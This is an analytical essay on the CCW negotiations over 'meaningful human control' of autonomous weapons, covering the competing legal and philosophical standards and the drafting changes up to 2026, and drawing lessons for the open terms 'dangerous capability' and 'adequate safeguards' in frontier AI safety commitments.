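# The long dispute over "meaningful human control" of weapons, and its lessons for undefined terms in AI safety commitments

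## The two debates and the terms they leave open

"Meaningful human control" is the demand that humans keep a significant degree of control over individual attacks when they use autonomous weapons. Campaigners proposed the phrase in 2013. Governments have argued in Geneva since 2014 about how much control to require, and no treaty defines the phrase. Companies building the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) have promised, in varying words, to hold back models with a "dangerous capability" unless they have "adequate safeguards". These terms are also open to interpretation. The weapons dispute is about ten years older, so it is a useful record of what can happen when people support a phrase before they agree on its meaning.

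### Autonomous weapons and the law of attack

An autonomous weapon is a weapon system that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening. Engaging a target means applying force to it.

Some loitering munitions, which are drones with built-in warheads, hunt enemy radars. A crew launches one towards an area where they expect to find radars. The drone circles while its software compares what the sensors pick up with a stored "target profile", here the signal of a certain kind of radar. When the two match, the drone dives and explodes. The crew chose the area and the kind of target, but not the particular radar or the time of the strike. In *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, an explainer for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), Davison stresses that the target sets off the strike, not the user.

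The same drone falls outside the definition if an operator on the ground picks each target. So does a missile that steers itself towards a target a person has already chosen. The definition does not require AI. A landmine explodes when something presses on it or comes near, with no further human decision, and *What are LAWS?*, a primer from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, counts mines among weapons with autonomous functions. (LAWS stands for "lethal autonomous weapon systems", the term diplomats use.) The primer also notes that states have no commonly agreed definition, but they are close to agreeing on its core. Sari (2026) finds that most definitions centre on selecting and engaging targets without human intervention, and the US Department of Defense uses nearly those words.

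International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, already binds anyone who attacks with such a weapon. Its main requirements for an attacker are distinction, proportionality and precautions.

The rule of distinction allows an attacker to aim only at combatants and military objectives. An object counts as a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Proportionality forbids an attack on even a lawful target when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Under the rule of precautions, an attacker must take feasible steps to check the target and spare civilians, and must call off the attack if the target turns out to be protected.

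All of this depends on facts that change. ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) gives the example of a civilian vehicle that an army requisitions to carry soldiers to the front. The vehicle may be a lawful target while it carries them, and is a civilian vehicle again afterwards. A soldier who lays down a rifle and raises his hands becomes protected within seconds, but to a sensor his movement may look much like that of a soldier about to shoulder a rifle. A person who fires at a chosen target can judge these facts at the time, whereas a person who switches on an autonomous weapon has to judge them beforehand, for a target nobody has yet picked.

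The ICRC concludes that the user must make sure every strike the weapon might carry out would be lawful, wherever and whenever it is active. It thinks this is possible only with strict limits on targets, area and duration. Radars and warships are easier cases because they are military by nature and stay that way. Lawyers disagree about whether an "attack" with an autonomous weapon begins when a person activates it or when a target triggers it, and the ICRC takes the first view.

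Governments disagree about whether existing law is enough. At the latest Geneva conference, Russia contended that it already covers autonomous weapons and the United States preferred voluntary norms, while most participating governments held that the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). That majority mainly wants to add a requirement of human control.

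### The convention, its expert group and consensus

The talks take place under the 1980 UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW* lists 128 parties, including the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel. The forum therefore includes the military powers whose conduct matters most, which is a large part of its appeal.

The convention itself contains general provisions, and the prohibitions are in protocols attached to it. The five existing protocols cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and explosive remnants of war. Any party may propose another, and a protocol on autonomous weapons would be the sixth. UNODA cites the 1995 laser protocol as a case where states banned a weapon before anyone had used it. Other precedents are less encouraging. When some CCW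 members opposed bans on anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions, supporters of the bans negotiated treaties outside the convention, in 1997 and 2007–2008 (Rosert 2021, *Majorities, Not Consensus*).

The parties hold a review conference every five years. Between conferences, a Group of Governmental Experts (the expert group) does most of the work on autonomous weapons. Despite its name, its members are the state delegations of all the CCW's parties. Other states, international organisations, civil society and academics may also attend, according to UNODA's *Meetings of the Group of Governmental Experts*. The group holds discussions, drafts texts and makes recommendations to the parties, who make the decisions.

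They decide by consensus, so a decision passes if no party objects. This is weaker than unanimity because, as Ebo and Prizeman (2026) explain in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations*, a state can dislike parts of a text, record its reservations and still let it through. But a single objection stops a proposal, and Human Rights Watch, in *Countering Consensus through Humanitarian Disarmament* (2021), blames this for the lack of progress on autonomous weapons at that year's review conference.

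The consensus rule is more a habit than a legal requirement. Disarmament Insight (2011), a blog on arms negotiations, noted that the CCW's article on new protocols does not contain the word "consensus". Rosert traces the habit to 1980, when delegates adopted the convention without a vote because they could not agree on how to vote.

These are the main dates, most of them from Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*:

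- 2013: The CCW's parties agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts on autonomous weapons; three such meetings followed, from 2014 to 2016.
- December 2016: The Fifth Review Conference set up the expert group, which first met in November 2017.
- 2019: The parties endorsed the expert group's eleven guiding principles, which reaffirm that international humanitarian law applies.
- December 2021: The Sixth Review Conference continued the talks but, as The National's *UN talks fail to reach agreement on killer robots* (2021) reported, stopped short of treaty negotiations.
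- 2023: The parties told the expert group to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument", without prejudging what kind of instrument.
- 2024: The group began work on the rolling text, the chair's successive drafts of those elements.
- November 2026: The Seventh Review Conference gave the expert group two more years and put off deciding whether the result will be binding.

### Frontier AI and what its developers promised

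Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Unlike a radar-hunting drone, which does one thing, a single frontier model can write software, explain chemistry and plan a project, and its developer cannot list beforehand everything people will do with it. Some of the model's abilities might help someone cause grave harm, for instance by building a biological or chemical weapon.

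The best-known promises about this are in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which 16 companies, including OpenAI, xAI, Samsung and China's Zhipu, signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. More organisations joined later. The commitments are voluntary, as Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported at the time.

Each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework, which is a developer's policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. According to a UK government press release, the frameworks should state the level at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated", would be "deemed intolerable", and what the company will do to stay below it. Each company also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it cannot keep risks below that level.

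That promise is strong, but it leaves each company to decide what counts as "intolerable", according to the law firm Freshfields' summary, *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. Companies agreed to take input on their thresholds from trusted actors, including their home governments "as appropriate", but they still set the thresholds themselves.

At the same summit, 27 nations also agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, including for when a model's capabilities could pose "severe risks" without "appropriate mitigations", in the words of the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

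The wording varies from text to text, but two ideas recur. A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could contribute to severe harm. Developers try to define it precisely with capability thresholds, the levels of a dangerous ability at which further safeguards are required. Adequate safeguards are measures that reduce the risk to an acceptable level, whether by training the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring how customers use it or protecting it from theft.

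Together, the two terms make a conditional rule. If a model has a dangerous capability, the developer must not release it without adequate safeguards. Someone has to settle both terms before anyone can apply the rule to a particular model.

### Three ways a term can be open

A threshold term determines when a duty or prohibition begins to apply. "Eighteen years old" is a closed threshold term in the law on buying alcohol, but the terms in the two debates are open.

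The undefined terms in the two debates play similar roles. The rolling text of November 2024 would prohibit the use of autonomous weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human judgement and control", the phrase that had by then replaced "meaningful human control" in the drafts. In that rule, "autonomous weapon" identifies the systems under scrutiny, and the phrase about control determines whether an army may use them. In AI safety commitments, "dangerous capability" identifies the models under scrutiny, and "adequate safeguards" determines whether a company may release them. The closest counterpart to "meaningful human control" is therefore "adequate safeguards", while "dangerous capability" corresponds more closely to "autonomous weapon".

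People tend to call all such terms "vague", which lumps together three different problems.

A term is ambiguous when it has several meanings. For example, a landlord and a tenant might sign an agreement for "biweekly" cleaning, which the landlord takes to mean every two weeks and the tenant takes to mean twice a week. They have to discover that they disagree and then pick one meaning, because measuring the flat won't settle what the word means.

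A vague term has one meaning but no sharp boundary. Suppose a block of flats forbids loud music after ten. Everybody knows what "loud" means and agrees that a drum kit breaks the rule and a quiet radio doesn't, but there is no exact volume at which loud begins. The residents could set the limit at 60 decibels, but they would then have to accept music played at 59.

Under delegation, the people who write the rule leave someone else to decide later. For example, a rule might say that a football match goes ahead if the referee judges the pitch fit to play. The players would want to know what the referee has to look at, whether she has a stake in the match, and whether anyone can overrule her, and a dictionary can't tell them any of this.

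These problems are worth separating because they need different remedies. A numerical threshold can make a vague term precise, but it can't resolve a disagreement between two delegations that mean different things by "control", because they would first have to agree on what to measure. Clearer criteria help whoever judges compliance, but they help less if the judge has a stake in the result.

Most real terms are open in more than one way. "Meaningful human control" looks ambiguous, since some would look for human control at the moment of each strike and others would count decisions made during design and before launch. It is also vague, because either kind of control comes in degrees. "Dangerous capability" is clearly vague, because a model's help with a pathogen could range from information found in any library to coaching through every step. The Seoul commitments add delegation by letting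 each company decide where to draw the line.

A rule can still work when one of its key terms is left open. The ban on disproportionate attacks depends on the word "excessive", which has no numerical threshold and which commanders have to apply on the spot. States wrote that word into a treaty in 1977, and they still treat the rule as law even though they argue, sometimes bitterly, about how to apply it. So open terms alone cannot explain why the Geneva talks have produced no treaty, and undefined key words are not enough reason to predict that AI commitments will fail.

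### Why compare them at all

The comparison is worth testing because people in both fields are trying to limit a technology while it changes, using terms whose meaning they have not settled. The weapons case offers more than ten years of drafts, objections and military practice to examine. AI developers and legislators still have time to change their wording if that record suggests they should.

The most obvious weakness of the comparison is that weapons talks are between states, while companies make most AI safety commitments. In Geneva, 128 parties need to agree on a common text, and any of them can block it. A company writing its own safety framework needs nobody's consent, so it can define "dangerous capability" without risking a similar deadlock. It can also choose a definition that favors itself, or change the definition later. The legal stakes differ as well, since a CCW protocol would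 bind the states that joined it and the Seoul commitments are voluntary. The parallel is closest where governments have to agree with one another about AI, as the 27 nations in Seoul said they would try to do.

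## What "meaningful human control" was meant to require

The phrase "meaningful human control" first appeared in *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper on British policy by Article 36, a group that campaigns for tighter legal limits on weapons. A minister had just told Parliament that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". But in 2011 Ministry of Defence officials had written that letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors would be "only a small technical step", and "entirely legal" if the system could properly assess the rules of war. The two positions are compatible if "human control" means very little, since a person always sets at least some limits on a mission. Article 36 added the word "meaningful" to require more control than that.

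Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems*, a November 2013 memo for diplomats, gives an example of what "meaningful human control" should exclude. A person presses a "fire button" every time a light comes on, with no other information. Although the person triggers every shot, wiring the light's signal directly to the weapon would have the same result.

The original paper set three requirements. The operator and the planners must have adequate information about the target area, the reason for attacking a particular object, the aim of the mission and the weapon's likely effects. A person must start the attack by a positive act. The people who weigh the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

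Meaningful human control does not require a person to pick out every target. The memo discusses sensor-fused weapons, which search an area for something like the heat of a tank's engine and strike the first match. That match could be a school bus, because its engine is also warm. A commander can still control such a weapon if it searches a small area for a short time, because she can then be expected to know what else is there.

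The full demand was for meaningful human control "over individual attacks". In 2014 the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) noticed that people were already leaving out the last three words, so the phrase could refer to control over a weapon system, over some of its functions or over each attack. Control over a weapon system doesn't guarantee control over each attack. An army may fire a well-tested missile that works exactly as its designers intended, even though no one has thought about what it will hit.

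Article 36 (2016) later accepted that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would have raised the same question of how much control is enough. It preferred "meaningful" partly because "appropriate" ties the standard to the context, an approach states eventually moved toward.

### How much the operator has to know

Many people supported "meaningful human control" but interpreted it differently. Amoroso and Tamburrini note in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* that even its supporters have not agreed on what it requires.

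The strictest version came from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group to which Article 36's staff belonged. In May 2014 it asked that a commander have "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area" and be able to react to any changes since the attack was planned. It also asked that the commander have time to deliberate about the target and a way to suspend or abort the attack quickly.

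Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, replied that hardly any weapon in history would meet this standard. Commanders have lacked a perfect picture of the target area since at least the catapult, and nobody can call back a thrown rock. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range may have seconds to decide, relies entirely on sensors and computers, and then leaves the guidance to the missile. At least 30 countries have defensive systems that shoot down incoming missiles or rockets without anyone pressing a button for each one. People set the rules for these systems, switch them on, watch them, and can switch them off. They argued that a definition that rules out all these weapons has little chance of adoption and doesn't identify what is new about autonomy.

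Their own definition has three parts:

- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
- They know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they are doing is lawful.
- Designers have tested the weapon, and the armed forces have trained its operators, so that they can control it effectively.

The list does not include the ability to recall a weapon after launch. Someone who understands how a missile behaves, and the conditions in which it fails, can control it by choosing when to fire.

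This standard is workable, but Horowitz and Scharre derived it from weapons that armed forces already use, so those weapons naturally meet it. The person at the fire button fails it, but little else seems likely to. The standard also depends heavily on existing law, because "enough" information means whatever a lawful attack requires. However, Horowitz and Scharre were not promoting the phrase. Their think tank, the Center for a New American Security, told the Geneva meeting that April that it took no position on whether the concept was useful or whether states should adopt it (CNAS 2015).

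### Why "individual attacks" matters

Roff and Moyes, the head of Article 36, began their 2016 paper, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, with what helps a person control any technology. The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent. Its user needs accurate information about the outcome she wants, how the technology works and where she is using it. People must act while that information is still fresh, with some potential to intervene in time afterwards. There must also be accountability "to a certain standard". Control in this sense covers design and training, the fighting itself and investigations afterwards.

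All of these come in degrees, and Roff and Moyes acknowledge that deciding how much of each is enough is a political choice. Their more distinctive argument is about the word "attack".

International humanitarian law puts duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", so the attack is the unit a person has to judge. One attack may include several strikes, for instance on a column of vehicles, and the law sets no maximum distance between the targets and no maximum duration. An autonomous weapon might strike objects of one type across a whole region, and lawyers might come to call all of those strikes a single attack. One decision at the start would then cover them all. A human would still judge every "attack", as the law requires, but the judgement would be worth much less because the commander would know very little about each place the weapon might strike.

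Roff and Moyes want control at the tactical level, the lowest level at which somebody has to apply the law, so a general's approval of the campaign is not enough. Article 36 adds that in equally complex surroundings, a larger area or a longer search always means less control, because people and vehicles come and go and the commander's intentions may change. Surroundings differ in complexity, though, and a large stretch of sea may be easier to understand than a small patch of land. Article 36 gives no figures for how large an area or how long a search is too much.

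### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, thought that engineers and policymakers lacked a theory of control, and took one from the debate on free will. According to John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Someone with a severe fear of open spaces may see that a stranger outside needs help but be unable to leave the house, so his behaviour doesn't respond to the reason he recognises. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons, but the process isn't his own because those reasons are somebody else's.

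Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the weapon and the people around it as one large decision-making process and turn the two conditions into "tracking" and "tracing".

Tracking means that the system's behaviour varies with the relevant human reasons and with the facts that bear on them. Suppose a commander's reasons include not striking when children are near the target. The system has to detect whether children are there, and not strike if they are. If the commander's reasons changed, its behaviour would have to change too. The test covers what the system would do in other circumstances as well as what it did, an idea borrowed from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge.

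Their example is an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies. It did very well, but researchers found that it was relying on the background, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in them. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. A weapon could likewise build up a good record by accident if it had only been used in places where there was nobody but the target to hit.

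Responsiveness doesn't have to be perfect, and designers can change the surroundings instead of the machine. A self-driving car that responds poorly to cyclists may still satisfy the condition if it has a lane to itself.

Tracing connects the outcome to at least one person involved in designing or using the system. That person must be able to understand what the system can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold her responsible for those effects. She need not be in control at the last moment. A drunk driver may be unable to steer when he crashes, but his responsibility traces back to his decision to drink before driving.

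This condition is easy to fail because the same person must understand both the weapon's limits and their own responsibility for its use. Programmers may know the limits very well but assume that commanders are responsible for how the weapon is used. Commanders may accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do.

The theory also implies that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack can be in meaningful control of it, because the weapon responds to her reasons, even though they are bad. This would alarm most campaigners, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept it because they regard control as necessary but not sufficient for acting well. They also accept that people will disagree about whose reasons are "relevant", so much of the uncertainty about what "meaningful" means becomes uncertainty about what "relevant" means.

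### Control as a set of limits

In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the ICRC, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) asked what a user has to be able to do and which measures would make it possible. They concluded that the user must have "reasonable certainty" about the weapon's effects in the place where she uses it, and must exercise her own judgement and intent over the use of force in each attack.

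Some of the measures limit the types of target the weapon can attack, the area it can search, how long it can loiter and the size of its explosion, or shut it down if it strays. Others control the environment, for example by keeping civilian ships out of a zone at sea or putting fences and warning signs around an area on land. A third group concerns the interaction between human and machine, so that someone can supervise the weapon and step in. Supervision requires a working communication link, a clear display and an operator who is still paying attention after several hours.

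Strength in one kind of control can partly make up for weakness in another. If an enemy is likely to jam the link, the user needs a narrower target profile and a reliable shutdown mechanism. A crew defending a ship against a volley of missiles can't examine them one by one, so it needs tighter limits on where and at what the system fires. Boulanin and colleagues think weapons aimed at people will probably need close human supervision in all circumstances, because a soldier can surrender at any moment. They can imagine narrow cases where weapons aimed at objects don't need supervision. They tried out fictional scenarios on land, at sea and in the air with a group of experts, and concluded that no single combination of controls was likely to suit every situation.

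These limits are easier to check than whether control is "meaningful", because an inspector can test if a munition shuts down after 30 minutes. Deciding how much certainty is "reasonable" still takes judgement.

The idea of "the user" is also a problem. Boulanin and colleagues, drawing on Merel Ekelhof (2019), point out that control over an attack may be spread among many people at different stages of a targeting cycle, including mission planners. The person who launches the weapon may therefore have only part of that control. Roorda, whose argument Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss, goes further, arguing that if commanders follow a proper targeting procedure, such as NATO's, nobody needs to take part in the final engagement.

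Boulanin and colleagues reply that earlier decisions cannot replace control at the point of use. This seems right, particularly for autonomous weapons, because planners can't study a target that nobody has picked yet the way they can study a bridge before a pilot bombs it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that people can exercise control from a distance, but doubt that today's procedures and training give commanders a good enough understanding of these weapons.

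### Whether the phrase adds anything to the law

Horowitz and Scharre asked supporters of a separate legal requirement for meaningful human control what it would add if an army can use a weapon in a way that respects distinction, proportionality and the other rules. They collected three answers.

One reason for human control is accountability. If a weapon malfunctions and strikes something nobody chose, perhaps no one is responsible. Advocates cite the American Patriot air defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 and killed the pilots. Another reason is that weighing civilian lives against military advantage is a moral judgement, which a person ought to make even if a machine could reach the same result. The last is safety, because a weapon that is lawful when it works may still hit many wrong targets when it fails.

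Article 36 also argues that telling armies to obey the law is not enough if new weapons gradually change what "an attack" means. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) adds that a legal requirement of control would not be new, since disarmament law already bans several weapons that lack it and other branches of law make control a condition of liability. Under command responsibility, for example, commanders are liable for failing to prevent their subordinates' crimes only if they had effective control over those subordinates.

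In *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, Crootof (2016) sees some benefit in an imprecise standard and thinks meaningful human control can usefully supplement the rules on targeting. But she wants an "interpretive floor", a minimum meaning that every interpretation must meet. She also warns against letting the new requirement override existing protections for civilians.

For example, suppose a commander can destroy an ammunition depot either with a bomb that a pilot releases or with an autonomous munition that would probably harm fewer civilians. The rule of precautions favours the munition, but a strict rule on human control might forbid it. Someone who thinks machines should never make such choices may accept the extra deaths to uphold that principle. Crootof thinks the existing protections should prevail.

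### One munition and six standards

In a hypothetical case, an officer sends a loitering munition over a square of enemy-held land, 10 km on each side, for 30 minutes. It searches for the signal of one type of mobile air defence radar and dives on the first match. If it finds nothing, it destroys itself over open ground. Surveillance that morning showed two such radars in the fields and a village in one corner of the square. The officer has trained with the munition, knows how often it mistakes one radar for another and will be held accountable for the result. She can cancel the strike by radio until the enemy jams the link a few minutes after launch.

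| Standard | Is she in meaningful control? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| International Committee for Robot Arms Control | No | She can't watch the whole square or stop the munition |
| Article 36, 2013 | Doubtful | Whether what she knows about the square is "adequate" |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Probably | Whether she knows enough to ensure that a strike would be lawful |
| Roff and Moyes | Doubtful | Whether the search is one attack, and whether a timer counts as intervention |
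| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Probably not | The munition responds to the radar and not to people beside it |
| Boulanin and colleagues | Not without tighter limits | How certain she can be about the effects, now that supervision has failed |

Part of this disagreement is about facts. A truck driving at 40 km/h covers 20 km in half an hour, which is more than the square's 14 km diagonal. Even with some time to pack up, a radar that was in a field at launch could be in the village before the munition finds it. If the officer learned that these radars never move during the day, or that the villagers had left, she would have a much better case under most of the standards. She could also limit the munition to a short flight over the fields. The same truck covers little more than 3 km in five minutes, so such a flight might satisfy Boulanin and colleagues. If she can't rule out a strike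 in the village, and such a strike would cause excessive harm, even Horowitz and Scharre's standard would count against her.

More information would not settle whether she must be able to change her mind, because people can agree that the link is dead and still disagree about whether that matters. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control treats the dead link as decisive. Horowitz and Scharre do not, because soldiers have always used weapons they couldn't recall. Their comparison with a thrown rock is less convincing here, since a rock lands within seconds and a good deal can happen in 30 minutes. Article 36 makes the need for intervention depend on how long the weapon operates, which seems more sensible than always requiring it or never requiring it.

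Roff and Moyes see the difficulty as partly one of legal interpretation. If the two radars protect the same airfield and the officer has examined both, she can plausibly say that she judged an attack on that air defence site. If the radars share only their signal, she has approved a category of object and left the munition to find an example. The law does not specify how far apart the radars can be before the first description stops being plausible.

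Suppose, finally, that the munition hits a radar alone in a field and nobody else is hurt. Horowitz and Scharre would have little reason to object. By the tracking condition, the officer may still have lacked control, because the munition would have dived the same way if the radar had been parked next to the village school. Someone who mainly wants control to ensure lawful attacks can accept a munition that can't recognize schools, provided the officer keeps it away from them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could accept that too, but only if she has actually kept it away, and in this case the village is inside the square.

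## How the wording changed from 2014 to September 2026

Governments have not adopted any of these six standards. Diplomats in Geneva looked for a phrase that every delegation could accept, and successive drafts often differ only in a verb or an adjective. The verb can determine whether an army must exercise control or is only advised to.

### From "meaningful human control" to "control"

The informal meetings of 2014 to 2016 negotiated no rules. Their mandate, which Digital Watch quotes, was "to discuss the questions related to emerging technologies" in this area. In 2014 the French chair recorded that some delegations found the notion of meaningful human control useful, while others thought it needed more work. By 2016 the recommendations to the coming review conference referred to "appropriate human involvement with regard to lethal force". That is a weaker demand than meaningful control,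 because a person who presses a fire button every time a light comes on is involved in the use of force without meaningfully controlling it.

The eleven guiding principles of 2019 used another term, "human-machine interaction", which may take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life and should ensure that its use is lawful. Under the principles, humans must remain responsible for decisions on the use of weapons, but none of the principles requires a person to control an attack. The word "control" appears in "a responsible chain of human command and control", a phrase about how armies are organised.

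The group met for ten days in March and July 2022. Its *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) did little to settle the wording, and mostly set out governments' rival proposals alongside points of existing law. In 2023 the group went further and agreed that "control" over these weapons "is needed" to uphold compliance with international law, though it did not specify "human" control. It also listed measures that states should take "when necessary", such as limiting the types of target and the duration and area of an operation. Much of the later drafting developed from this 2023 text.

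### A prohibition becomes a need

In 2024 the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, combined proposals that governments had already made into a single document for delegates to debate, called the rolling text. In *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* (2024), Article 36 welcomed the first version for collecting points on which many states had agreed for some time. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists five more versions of all or part of the text between March and early September 2025, along with the chair's background paper on the phrase about human control. In September, delegates were still debating what that phrase meant, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025).

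The draft of November 2024 would have prohibited the use of autonomous weapons without "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The term "context-appropriate" let the amount of control vary with the circumstances, but an army that lacked the required control could not use the weapon. Article 36 (2025) considered the link between human control and compliance with the law "central to the whole 'rolling text'".

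The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, kept the phrase but dropped the prohibition. Under this draft, such judgement and control "is needed" to ensure that the weapons' use and effects comply with international law. The draft still prohibits weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, that are inherently indiscriminate or otherwise incapable of lawful use, or whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit "as required by IHL". Existing law arguably forbids all of these already.

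Suppose an army leaves a sentry gun running on a front line for a month with nobody watching it, and the gun fires only at enemy soldiers. Under the November 2024 wording, an investigator can prove a violation by showing that nobody exercised suitable control. Under the December 2025 wording, the army can reply that control is a means of complying with the law and that its use of the gun complied. That reply may well be wrong, since if no wounded or surrendering soldier came into view, the army was just lucky. But the investigator now has to argue about the gun's effects, which are much harder to prove than the absence of a supervisor.

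Human Rights Watch raised this in January 2026, when the chair explained his changes to observers at an online meeting (Acheson 2026, *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*). In its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026), it asked states to ban any system that by its nature rules out human control, whether the text called that control "meaningful human control" or used the chair's phrase. It added that the specific term mattered less. Campaigners had defended "meaningful" for more than a decade, and Human Rights Watch, one of the best known, was now willing to give up the word in return for a firm prohibition.

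The December draft does contain a list of measures through which states "should ensure" control. They should:

- run the weapons under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations and "due regard for ethical considerations";
- make sure that those responsible can adequately anticipate and control the effects, including by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements;
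- prevent the system from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention;
- be able to deactivate it in time, or build in a way for it to destroy or disable itself;
- keep it within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects.

These are much more concrete than "context-appropriate", and an inspector could check most of them. Several resemble the limits that Boulanin and colleagues recommended. However, they are advice, because the text says "should". The list also opens with "inter alia" (among other things), so a government could claim to have secured control in some way that isn't listed.

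The draft's section on reducing risks lists what states should do "in addition to their legal obligations", including ensuring context-appropriate human judgement and control across a weapon's life cycle. That qualifier weakens the draft because it makes control something extra, whereas two pages earlier the draft treats control as something an army needs in order to obey the law. In *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the group's March session, Stop Killer Robots asked delegates to delete the qualifier because the campaign wanted the section to become binding.

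### The word "human" moves

The phrase itself changed soon after the final session opened on 31 August 2026. The UN publishes transcripts of the public meetings, but they are produced by speech-recognition software and are not official records. Paragraph numbers are also unreliable, since the clause on legal reviews of new weapons was number 39 early that week and number 37 on the last evening.

According to one of these transcripts, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair suggested replacing "human judgement and control" with "control and human judgement". "Human" naturally applies to both nouns in the old order but only to "judgement" in the new one, so the control might come from a timer or a software limit. The chair also moved the context into a separate paragraph about the circumstances that people should consider.

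Israel welcomed the change because it thought the old phrase could easily be read as requiring ongoing human control while the weapon operates. The United Kingdom thought the judgement had to stay human but saw human mechanisms as only one part of the controls that keep a weapon lawful, so it agreed with the new word order. Portugal thought control must also be inherently human. Greece and Canada preferred the old wording but could accept the new one. Greece was satisfied because the rest of the text made clear that humans exercise the control, and Canada wanted to keep the sentence on the role of humans.

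The surrounding text had weaknesses too. The chair's suggestion allowed people to exercise control "directly or indirectly", and Bangladesh worried that their involvement would become "merely remote or procedural". One proposal, apparently Ireland's, would have required people to keep the capacity to act on their judgement for as long as the system operates. Singapore objected that this seemed to imply constant human control, which contradicts the idea of autonomy, and that a crew defending against missiles seconds away could not do it. After twelve years of talks, this was the same disagreement as in the case of the officer with the dead radio link.

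The ICRC read the new phrase as fairly demanding. In its view, the law requires humans to control a weapon's effects "in the circumstances of a specific attack", though not necessarily to control the weapon itself directly. That is close to what Article 36 asked for in 2013. Turkey read the same words much more narrowly. According to another United Nations transcript, it stated for the record on the last evening that they set no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law and do not require constant direct human control. The transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records that the following week Russia told the committee preparing the review conference that human control was important and that states should decide its "specific forms and methods" themselves. On Russia's reading, the phrase mainly leaves each army to decide whether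 its own control is adequate.

### Shall, should, must and can

The group had to leave open whether an eventual instrument would be binding, so any verb that implied an answer was a problem. The chair remarked during the week that verbs were "something of a headache", and India asked for modal verbs that would not settle the question.

The clearest loss was a paragraph on making and selling weapons, which the chair removed on 3 September 2026. Under the December 2025 draft, states "shall refrain" from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody can use lawfully, with a narrow exception for training and countermeasures. According to the United Nations transcript of that morning's session, the chair explained that some delegations could not accept "shall" because it implies a treaty, while "should" risked "watering down existing obligations". Austria,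 Belgium, Brazil and others regretted the removal. Cuba pointed out that a majority in the room had supported the paragraph, according to the afternoon transcript. The chair left the matter to future negotiations.

Russia contested other verbs, according to a United Nations transcript from earlier that week. It did not want the clause on attacking civilians to begin with "it is prohibited" and suggested saying that civilians "must not be" the object of an attack. Yet it objected to "must" in a clause on investigating possible violations, because it regarded the word as dictating to states in their internal affairs. Lawyers for the United States wanted the clause on civilians to refer to an attack "by means of" autonomous weapons, not "by" them, because a weapon is not a person and has no object of attack.

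The verb in the clause on legal reviews of new weapons became stronger. The December 2025 draft recommended these reviews, while the version on the last evening used "must". But the chair had reworded the clause to allow for governments' differing obligations, and Turkey recorded its understanding that each state has to conduct reviews only to the extent that its own treaty obligations require. Turkey has not joined Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty whose Article 36 requires such reviews, so the stronger verb may have changed very little for it.

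The chair's 2026 suggestions phrased several measures as things a user "can" do, such as limit the weapon's operation. Bangladesh feared that this wording would turn essential safeguards into options. The ICRC read it as requiring that the user be able to do these things, even if she doesn't do them every time. On that reading, an officer who could have set a timer on her munition would satisfy the measure on limiting operation even if she didn't set it. The ICRC considered the measures a minimum and opposed any suggestion that they were optional, while Canada did not regard them as existing or cumulative obligations.

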